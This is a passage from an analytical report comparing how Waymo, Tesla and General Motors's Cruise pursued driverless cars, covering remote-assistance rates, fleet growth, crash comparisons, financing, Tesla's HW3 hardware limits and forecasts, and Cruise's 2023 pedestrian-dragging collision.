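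Engineers test the system on closed courses and in simulation. Replaying a recorded drive is of limited use because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, a van following the car in the recording will pass straight through it in the replay. Waymo therefore simulates other road users who react. Another program, the Critic, searches real and simulated driving for mistakes and uncomfortable manoeuvres, and experts review the results before the company decides whether to launch.

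Waymo removed the driver in stages. When it began selling rides in parts of Arizona in 2018, backup drivers sat behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Developing full self-driving directly therefore also involves a supervised phase, but company staff do the supervising, and the company does not have to sell driver assistance in the meantime.

Waymo now launches in a city in stages. In Dallas, it opened in February 2026 to people who had joined a list and let anyone book from 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people in the city. It had yet to begin driverless testing on the freeways, the last step before carrying passengers there. The people on the list were presumably keener than most, but the fact that so many rode is evidence against the premise about gradual trust.

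When a car's software can't determine what to do, the car can stop and get help from Waymo's remote staff. This happened 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, according to data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles.

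Waymo's cars can run with nobody at the wheel even though they need help this often, because they can usually stop and wait for it, as Evans suggested. A driver who has to prevent a crash, by contrast, may have only a second or two. Stopping on a freeway is dangerous, which is one reason to leave freeways until last.

### Fifteen cities and 4,000 cars

By the end of September 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities, counting San Francisco and San José as one. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of that month, which brought the total to 14, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Another city opened later in September, according to Browning (2026), in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gave the total as 13 metropolitan areas, but his table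 lists 14, and he noted that counting San José separately would make 15.

The table combines mileage that Waymo publishes with fleet figures that Herger took from Bloomberg.

| | Driverless miles up to March 2026 | Cars, September 2026 | Area served (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | Over 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 million | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | Over 900 | Over 120 |
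| Austin | 15.8 million | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Nine newer cities | Not listed | Over 500 | About 540 |

These areas total about 1,600 square miles. Waymo then added nearly 250 more in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), bringing the total to roughly the land area of Delaware.

The fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to people familiar with the plan (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The cars now cover about 50 million driverless miles every quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

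Weekly rides are harder to establish, but Waymo probably provides somewhat fewer than 650,000. California had 357,000 rides a week in September and has about 55% of the fleet, which implies around 650,000 rides in total if cars elsewhere are as busy. They are probably less busy, because several of the other cities have only just opened. In February Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Herger estimated about 4 million a month, also assuming that cars elsewhere were equally busy, but he started from 1.4 million in the Bay Area. That looks too high, because Hubbard's figures imply only about 1.3 million a month for the whole of California in July and August.

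### Nearly half the miles without a rider

California's data are more detailed than anything Waymo publishes nationally. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 24 a day for each car. That was its busiest month there, with 50% more rides than a year earlier, but its total for the quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million.

Over the same quarter the cars drove 33.3 million miles, an increase of 18%. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of that distance, up from 41.1%. Some of this is unavoidable, since a car has to reach the next customer. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may also have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars into new territory before offering rides there. Empty miles still wear out tyres, use electricity and lead to requests for remote help.

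Hubbard thinks the fall in rides during July and August had to do with freeways, which Waymo had stopped using in May and returned to only gradually from the end of July. In mid-August, California's Public Utilities Commission approved a much larger service area covering 18 counties, but in November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban.

The company reported 201 collisions in the quarter (6.0 per million miles), down from 291. This is the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the commission has published comparable data. The rate includes any contact, however slight, so it cannot be compared with the rate of crashes that human drivers report to the police.

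### Comparing the crashes with those of human drivers

The best independent comparison accounts for this difference by sorting the crashes one at a time. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, with the reports that federal rules require from companies testing or running driverless cars. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents from July 2021 to the end of 2024. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736.

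The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed their disagreements. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported, even counting the doubtful ones.

Waymo accounted for 89 of those, including 64 in about 50 million miles of driverless operation. For human drivers, the researchers used police records from the same urban areas and years, covering about 222 billion miles. They left out freeways because Waymo did not yet run driverless cars on them. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

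The results varied by city. The IIHS summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

The weak point is the researchers' judgement about which crashes human drivers would report. If they had wrongly dismissed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 36% below the human rate. The figures also do not adjust for time of day, and the human mileage covers whole urban areas, while Waymo chose where in them to operate. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

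Waymo's own figures cover more driving and are consistent with this. Waymo calculates that up to March 2026 its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of fault. That is a difference of 47 crashes, which implies that three occurred when about 50 would have been expected. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by September the cars had driven 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than expected.

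That distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock's test requires of a fleet with no deaths. The institute found no fatal crash in its data, but the data end in 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of those miles. Waymo therefore has a strong record on injuries, but there is still little evidence about deaths or about its safety on freeways, where it has far less experience.

### Capital, losses and customers

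In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from investors, who valued it at $126 billion. In October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. This suggests that lenders saw a fair amount of risk.

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, does not report Waymo's results separately but includes them with those of other businesses in its "Other Bets" division. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division's revenue is a poor guide to Waymo's fares, because it grew by only 8% while rides in California grew by 53%.

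If Waymo caused half of the loss, it lost about $20 for every mile its cars drove, which no taxi fare would cover. However, much of the money presumably goes on engineering and preparing new cities, and those costs do not rise with each ride. Waymo could therefore lose less per mile as it grows, even if its total losses continue to rise.

Waymo does not publish what a finished car costs. At an assumed $100,000 each, the 16,000 cars it plans to add would cost $1.6 billion, about a third of the loan. The newest sensors and computers it fits to carmakers' vehicles reportedly cost a fraction of the previous set, about as much as a high-end driver-assistance system. If so, Waymo has got much of the price reduction that was supposed to favour firms selling millions of cars.

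Waymo also reaches customers without dealers. In most cities people book through its own app, but in Austin and Atlanta, which have about 13% of the fleet, they book through Uber. Uber's existing customers are a complementary asset in Teece's sense, but Waymo can evidently pay for access to them in some cities and do without them in others. That leaves Uber in a weak position to demand a large share of the fares.

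### The "false summit"

Waymo now argues that improving driver assistance in stages does not lead to driverless cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in the last of his ten lessons from August 2026: "Simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit." A false summit is a lower point on a mountain that looks like the top from below.

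Thirumalai's two reasons are that full autonomy needs a system designed for it from the start, and that such a system matures only by driving with no human in the car. Supervised driving and simulation can hide problems. For example, a delivery van might block a narrow street, and the supervising driver might steer round it before the car has planned a way past. The engineers may record a minor intervention and never learn that the car would have been stuck there for ten minutes.

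Lambert read the post as an attack on Tesla, which it does not name (*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, 2026). Thirumalai also told Axios that better AI would not be enough by itself (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He said that even the largest models produce made-up information, and that a car can't start over the way a user can reload a page.

His point about experience is convincing. Waymo had trouble with closed freeway lanes after more than 200 million driverless miles, mostly on city streets, so new conditions can reveal faults that did not appear in all those miles. But this is an argument for removing the driver at some stage, and a firm on the staged route can do that too, as Waymo did after its miles with backup drivers.

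The claim about design has less evidence behind it. Thirumalai does not describe any driver-assistance system that engineers tried to develop into a driverless one and had to abandon. Waymo ended its own attempt because people trusted the system too much. Neither account suggests that the software had stopped improving or that the car lacked the right sensors. The 2012 trial is evidence that the stages between driver assistance and full self-driving are dangerous, but it does not show whether a company can reach full self-driving by going through them.

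His claim is easier to defend if it is limited to cars already sold, which may lack hardware that driverless operation needs. Their maker could still add that hardware to a later model and reuse much of the software. Another lesson Thirumalai reports is that a few large models trained on vast amounts of data work better than many small ones that engineers design by hand. If that is right, recordings from millions of customers' cars should be more useful now than they were in 2012, which would help the carmakers.

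Waymo also has an interest in the answer, since it competes with Tesla for passengers and investors. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a more direct test of the argument than anything Waymo can do.

### One mile in 16,000

The obvious objection to Waymo's approach is that it has been very slow. Its public driverless service opened in Phoenix only in 2020, 11 years after the project began, and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo's cars now drive 50 million miles a quarter, or about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States.

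Waymo has grown fast from this small base. Its cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024 and now drive roughly 200 million a year, a fivefold increase in about two years. If Waymo kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1% of American driving in a little over six years. If it grew by 50% a year, as its September rides in California did, it would take 12 to 13 years.

Waymo is also opening cities faster. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by the end of September. In February it said the new money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo, but by the end of October it had opened about nine. A carmaker can sell a new driver-assistance feature across a whole country at once. Those cars still need drivers, though, so the carmaker's head start is useful only if the remaining step to driverless operation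 is short.

The other part of the reply is that few carmakers could afford to lose $2 billion a quarter on a side business for long. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 20 times the loss of the whole division that contains Waymo. Its advertising business allowed it to absorb such losses, and a newcomer without such a parent might have had to sell driver assistance to survive. Alphabet's support also has limits. Its shares lost $482 billion in value the day after it published those results, chiefly over worries about its search business, and Hong notes that Waymo is relying more on outside investors and lenders to pay for its growth.

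## Tesla: a newcomer on the staged route

Tesla had no parent like Alphabet, but it had cars to sell. It introduced a driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in 2015 and improved it for ten years. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with no Tesla employee in the car. That makes Tesla the most important test of the staged route so far.

### From lane centring to door-to-door driving

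The first Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring, mostly for motorways. It used a camera and chip from Mobileye. Tesla had been building the hardware into new cars for about a year before the software was ready, so in October 2015 owners could download the feature to cars they already had. Tesla and Mobileye ended their partnership in 2016, after a man using Autopilot in Florida died when his car drove under a lorry's trailer. Tesla then developed its own system.

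In October 2016 Tesla said that all its new cars had the hardware they would need for full self-driving, at a level of safety well above a human driver's. The cars had eight cameras, a radar and ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. Customers could pay in advance for the software, called Full Self-Driving, although it did not exist yet. Selected owners began testing it on city streets in 2020, and anyone in North America who had bought the software could use it from late 2022. By then Tesla was dropping the radar and ultrasonic sensors and relying on cameras alone.

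Today's version drives from door to door while the owner watches, so it is still Level 2. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in 2024. In China it now sells the product as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, 刘's (2026) account of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026.

### What customers' cars send back

Tesla's cars record far too much video to send all of it to the company, so engineers decide which situations they need and software in the cars picks out matching recordings. Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI work, gave an example in 2019. The system kept mistaking a bicycle on a car's rear rack for a separate cyclist. His team used the fleet to collect images of bicycles attached to cars, labelled each car and its bicycle as a single object, and retrained the network on them.

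New software can also run in the background while a person drives. If it would have braked and the driver did not, the car can save the clip, and engineers can check whether braking was right. Later frames help because they show where a half-hidden pedestrian went. When Karpathy's team trained the cars' software to judge distance and speed without radar in 2021, it used 221 triggers like this for saving clips and collected a million ten-second clips over seven rounds of training and testing.

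No robotaxi company has a fleet close to the size of Tesla's. But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 with a few hundred cars, more than five years before Tesla did. A small fleet was evidently enough for a company that also used lidar and detailed maps. Tesla's much larger supply of recordings may explain how it managed without them.

### One network from camera to steering wheel

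Until 2023 Tesla's system had two parts. Neural networks turned the camera images into a description of the lanes, vehicles and people around the car, and some 300,000 lines of hand-written code then determined how the car drove. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a single network replaced most of that code. It takes in several seconds of video and the car's speed and route, and outputs steering and acceleration. Engineers train it on recordings of human drivers, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output is close to what a good driver did in the same situation.

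Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's current head of AI, defended this design in October 2025. He argued that it is very hard to write a rule for how much a splash matters when a driver has to choose between going through a large puddle and briefly using the oncoming lane. He also compared chickens crossing a road with geese standing on it. A list of objects and positions would make the two scenes look alike, but a network that works directly from the video can pick up the difference.

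The drawback is that engineers cannot look up the faulty line of code after a mistake. They have to find or simulate more examples, retrain the network and check that nothing else has got worse. Waymo, which also relies on large models, keeps a separate system to check each planned path.

Tesla sends owners each new version as a download. It began releasing version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026 and described it as 25 times better than its predecessor at handling critical safety situations, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This ratio doesn't show how often either version fails. If it were right, though, it would reduce a 53-fold reliability gap to about 2-fold, but a 533-fold gap would still be about 21-fold.

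### From 42 cars to more than a thousand

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It first carried passengers without a monitor in January 2026. Notebookcheck describes the cars as off-the-shelf Model Ys running a separate, unsupervised branch of the Full Self-Driving software. This is good evidence that engineers can develop an assistance system into a driverless one, because neither the car nor its sensors had to change.

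Tesla's fleet remained tiny for almost a year. A Texas law requiring driverless operators to register took effect on 28 May 2026, and the state's list showed 42 Tesla vehicles and 577 Waymo vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

The table combines mileage Tesla announced with counts from the Texas registry. The September count is from TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, the 17 November count is from IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), and the latest is from Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

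| 2026 | Teslas in the Texas registry | Of which Cybercabs | Unsupervised miles in all cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 0 | Not announced |
| 22 July | Not reported | Not reported | 380,000 |
| Early September | 420 | 45 | Over 1 million |
| October | Not reported | 319, then 573 by the end of the month | About 3.1 million by the 18th |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 773 | Not announced |
| Late November | About 1,840 | 1,107 | Not announced |
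| 2 December | Not reported | Not reported | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles |

The late-November total assumes that the 734 Model Ys listed on 17 November were still registered. A registered car may not be carrying passengers. Hale reports that riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs, and that Tesla maintains its own entries in the registry. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a crowd-sourced estimate of just over 1,300 robotaxis in all.

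Kothari could not establish whether the 10 million miles include supervised ones. They may all be unsupervised. Tesla's best week up to mid-October was 558,000 miles, and weekly mileage would have had to grow by about 18% every week after that for the unsupervised total to reach 10 million by 2 December. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla described its weekly growth as double-digit in September. In Austin, its weekly growth reached 30% in one October week.

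Tesla has expanded where the rules are easiest. It certified its own software as Level 4 under the new Texas law (Tesla North, *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous*, 2026). Texas still has to authorise each operator and can restrict or revoke that authorisation (TxDMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). By December, Tesla's robotaxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla needed a monitor in every car. It had logged only 562 miles of official testing in California since 2016, while Waymo logged more than 13 million before getting its driverless permit there (EVXL, *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, 2026).

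### One week in Austin

In the week to 18 October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor, compared with Waymo's average of about 406,000 miles a week there in the spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it "was never a real contest".

Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Musk compared Tesla's best week with a quarterly average for Waymo that was already several months old. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's best. Almost four-fifths of Tesla's miles that week were in Austin, and Waymo drove more miles in Phoenix, in Los Angeles and in the Bay Area than Tesla drove in total.

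Still, Tesla had 42 registered cars in Texas less than five months earlier. It can build its own robotaxis, and on 26 November alone it registered 285 Cybercabs. Waymo has to buy vehicles from carmakers and fit them out. The Austin comparison therefore supports the premise that factories are an advantage, at least once a firm has software that can drive without supervision.

The staged route took about as long as the direct one. Tesla took 10 years to go from Autopilot to carrying its first passengers without a driver, and Google's project took 11 years to open its service to the public in Phoenix. Tesla also started later, when the machine-learning methods that both companies now use were more advanced.

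Tesla's last stage has looked a lot like Waymo's. It put staff in the cars, removed them city by city and restricted the service to mapped-out zones. Although Tesla had sold millions of cars across the country, it couldn't switch on driverless operation nationwide.

### Crashes with and without a monitor

Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin up to January 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which makes one crash every 57,000 miles. EVXL put the human average at one every 200,000 miles, including unreported minor crashes, so Tesla's cars crashed about 3.5 times as often.

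That comparison is probably too harsh, because companies have to report even slight contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported only 22% of Waymo's crashes to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three police-reportable crashes, or one every 260,000 miles. The national average for human drivers is one every 533,000 miles. Three crashes are too few to establish a rate, and city streets have more crashes than the average American road. But for nearly all of this distance, the cars had monitors who were supposed to prevent crashes.

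Tesla's record without monitors looks better. Its safety report for 22 January to 18 October 2026 lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) reports that Tesla calculated human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same 3.1 million miles. By that benchmark, a clean record is very unlikely to be luck. But Kalra and Paddock's test, which uses a national injury rate, requires about 4 million miles without an injury, more than Tesla had driven.

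Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured people happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver aboard.

How much remote help the cars get also matters. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic who goes through the federal crash reports, counted five interventions by remote operators and questioned whether the system was Level 4. Under the SAE standard, staff may advise a stuck driverless car, but a person who steers it remotely is driving it. The Level 4 label is defensible if Tesla's staff only move cars that have already stopped safely, but if they take over in moving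 traffic, some of the miles counted as unsupervised are actually supervised remotely.

### Four million cars with a slow memory

Tesla promised in 2016 that cars already sold would become driverless through software. The first computers were too weak, and Tesla replaced them free for customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. Tesla designed the replacement computer, HW3, itself and fitted it to new cars from 2019 to about 2023. Roughly four million cars have it.

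A driving computer stores the network's internal numbers in memory and rereads them for each new set of camera images. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read them, limits how large a network the car can run. Tesla had published figures of 68 gigabytes a second for an HW3 chip and 224 for its successor, AI4. At the shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk said HW3 effectively had only about an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, instead of the third those figures implied. He blamed a part of the chip's design that Tesla had taken from another company. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) puts HW3's effective bandwidth at about 28 gigabytes a second.

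Suppose the cameras deliver 36 images a second and the chip reads the whole network once for each of them. The largest network it can run is then the bandwidth divided by 36:

| | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Largest network (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| HW3 as published | 68 | 1.9 |
| HW3 in practice | 28 | 0.8 |
| AI4 | 224 | 6.2 |

Engineers can reduce the load on the hardware, for example by running some parts of the network less often, but a car with HW3 will always have much less capacity to work with. Musk had already conceded in April that these cars would never drive unsupervised. Their owners are getting a reduced version of the current software and still have to supervise the car.

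Tesla announced a retrofit in April, but Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, considers it practically abandoned. Musk has instead offered owners a discount on a new car or a transfer of the software they paid for, without giving terms. Shareholders voted a question about upgrades into the top five for Tesla's October earnings call, but the company skipped it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

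The likely cost explains Tesla's reluctance to retrofit HW3 cars. Suppose that the owners of 15% of the four million HW3 cars bought Full Self-Driving outright, and that a new computer, new cameras and labour cost $2,000 a car. Retrofitting those 600,000 cars would cost $1.2 billion and, at four hours each, occupy 1,200 mechanics for a year. Retrofitting all four million would cost $8 billion, and most of their owners have never paid for the software.

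Refusing could also be expensive. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the defect, and in August 2025 a federal judge in California already allowed a group of owners to sue together over Tesla's claims about its hardware.

These cars are still useful to Tesla because they can send back recordings and their owners can subscribe to supervised driving. But they will not become robotaxis, and the expectation that they would is what made the installed base look so valuable. The newer cars with AI4 have a better chance, since Tesla's driverless Model Ys are of the same generation. Owners of AI4 cars may also worry about being left behind, because Tesla plans to start mass production of AI5, with about ten times the computing power, in the second quarter of 2027.

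The same problem would be worse for an established carmaker. Tesla put cameras and a powerful computer in every car, even when the owner never paid to use them, and it still misjudged the hardware that four million of the cars would need.

### What owners pay

Tesla has 1.7 million paying users of Full Self-Driving, according to 刘, but many of them bought the package outright instead of subscribing. In January 2026, Tesla put that share at about 70% of the 1.1 million customers it had then. If everyone who has joined since is a subscriber, there are about 930,000 subscriptions. At $99 a month, the American price in early 2026, they would bring in about $1.1 billion a year.

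Even the lower figure would cover the $1 billion development budget assumed earlier, although Tesla probably spends well above that. The premise that driver assistance can pay for its own development is therefore more plausible for Tesla than for the carmaker in the earlier example, which charged $300 a year. Only about 17% of the roughly ten million cars Tesla has sold have a paying user, compared with 30% in that example, but a subscriber pays four times as much. Customers presumably pay this much because the system drives from door to door, and perhaps because some expect it to become driverless.

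Investors also help by paying a very high share price. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that autonomy supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value. No established carmaker has shareholders as patient about profits.

### A recall, a verdict and a name

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, after NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks, which cost it very little and didn't require owners to visit a garage. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

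A 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, was more costly for Tesla. A driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when his Tesla ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides and seriously injured Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

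Both the SAE standard and Tesla's instructions made the driver responsible for watching the road, but this did not protect the company from liability. If the verdict stands, it weakens the premise that gradual exposure to automation is helpful, because the driver had come to trust a system that still required his attention. The award equals more than a fifth of the lower estimate of Tesla's annual subscription income, so a handful of similar verdicts could use up a year of that income.

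More cases may follow. Tesla reported a record 236 crashes involving driver assistance for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deadly crashes and the heavily redacted federal records that make such cases hard to examine.

More people use the system every year, so a rising number of crashes does not prove that it is getting more dangerous. Tesla calculates that cars using it have major crashes at one-ninth the American average rate. But people were supervising the system, mostly in fairly new cars, so the figure is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

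California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 a judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and dropped the threat in February 2026 after the company stopped using the word "Autopilot" in California. The dispute lasted more than three years, and Tesla needs permits from the same department to test and run driverless cars in the state.

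### Ten years of forecasts

Dow (2026) notes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that for about a decade, Tesla has promised unsupervised driving by the end of the following year.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About a dozen, with monitors, in June 2025 |
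| Mid-2025 | 1,000 robotaxis within months | 42 in Texas in May 2026 |
| January 2026 | Supervised system approved in Europe and China in February | Nine EU countries by the autumn; Tesla still waiting for EU-wide and Chinese approval in December |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars by mid-2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" in 2027 | Open |

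Musk gave the last forecast at the shareholder meeting and said he was 99% confident of it. He was far more cautious there about the Cybercab. Tesla has invited some customers to buy one for $29,990 plus $299 a month, but it would sell only "a few" in December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do so isn't finished. Ehsan adds that Cybercabs run only inside fixed areas and that Musk expects Tesla to keep most of the cars. Tesla would have less reason for these precautions if it were about to make its cars work everywhere.

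The forecasts have been wrong mainly about time and scale. Tesla now has robotaxis, but they arrived more than five years after Musk's date, and their number is closer to a thousand than a million. His pay package, which shareholders approved in November 2025, includes targets of a million robotaxis and ten million Full Self-Driving subscriptions. Tesla has less than a fifth of that many subscriptions, even counting everyone who bought Full Self-Driving outright. Driverless operation in some customers' cars by the end of 2027 is plausible if it begins with recent models in a few states. Driverless operation everywhere by then would require approval from regulators who have so far allowed only the supervised version, or nothing at all.

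### Why established carmakers cannot take much comfort

Tesla's progress supports the premises about money and engineering and partly supports the one about data. None of these benefits is specific to established carmakers, whose own advantages were their factories, dealers and experience with regulators.

Tesla acquired factories as it grew, buying its first in 2010, a plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors and Toyota had once run together. The Cybercab shows that such assets are useful, but also that a newcomer can get them in the 15 years or so that self-driving takes to develop. Tesla is now adapting its service centres in Austin, Dallas, Orlando and Fort Lauderdale to look after robotaxis. It has never had franchised dealers, so no dealer contracts restricted its software updates. Its relations with regulators have often been poor, and it started in a place where it could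 certify itself.

Tesla had no older design to protect, so it also avoided the architectural problem that Henderson and Clark described, and it kept its recordings because it wrote the driving software itself. An established carmaker following the same route has to change how its cars fit together, persuade customers to pay far more for driver assistance, and accept years of losses and lawsuits before it can remove the driver. Some could perhaps do it, but their own history helps them less the more closely they have to copy Tesla to succeed.

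## General Motors: both routes inside one established carmaker

General Motors (GM) already had the factories that Tesla needed years to acquire, as well as dealers and a long history with regulators. From 2017 to 2024 it followed both routes at once, in separate projects with similar names. Its subsidiary Cruise developed robotaxis, while GM's own engineers worked on Super Cruise, the hands-free system it sells in private cars. GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, and it now hopes to reach driverless operation by improving Super Cruise.

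### From a kit for Audis to a taxi service

Cruise started out in driver assistance. Its founders planned in 2014 to sell a $10,000 kit that would let certain Audis steer themselves on motorways under the driver's supervision. They had turned to driverless cars for cities by the time GM bought the company in 2016.

GM left Cruise in San Francisco with its own management and let it raise money from outside investors, including SoftBank, Honda and Microsoft, who valued it at about $30 billion in 2021. This arrangement was close to the separate division that Christensen and colleagues recommend to established firms. GM also contributed the vehicle engineering and manufacturing that a start-up lacks. It built Cruise's cars, modified Chevrolet Bolts, on its own assembly line in Michigan, and it developed the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals.

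The service came later than GM had planned. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, says in Fortune's *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026) that she no longer makes predictions, because she once expected to have self-driving cars on the road in 2019. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, but only at night and in part of the city. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers across the city at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its crews' way.

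By that autumn GM's subsidiary Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles, not far behind the leader, Waymo, which had driven about 7 million. Driverless miles are the measure that matters most for this question.

Cruise's cars needed far more help, however. In November 2023, the company confirmed that its cars contacted remote staff every four to five miles. Waymo's cars in California now do so about once every 200 miles. Waymo has had three more years to improve, and the two companies may count requests differently. Cruise also said that many of its requests were precautionary. Even so, a gap of more than fortyfold suggests that Cruise expanded before its software was ready.

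### The collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in central San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her before stopping. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

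Pulling over is often right for a driverless car after a crash, and a driver-assistance system leaves that decision to the driver. A human driver would very probably have realised that a person was under the car. The collision illustrates the difference between driving and stopping safely, which SAE International treats as two functions. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how the software responded after a crash.

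The service ended because of how Cruise reported the collision. Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff at the meetings planned to play the full video and let officials see for themselves, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

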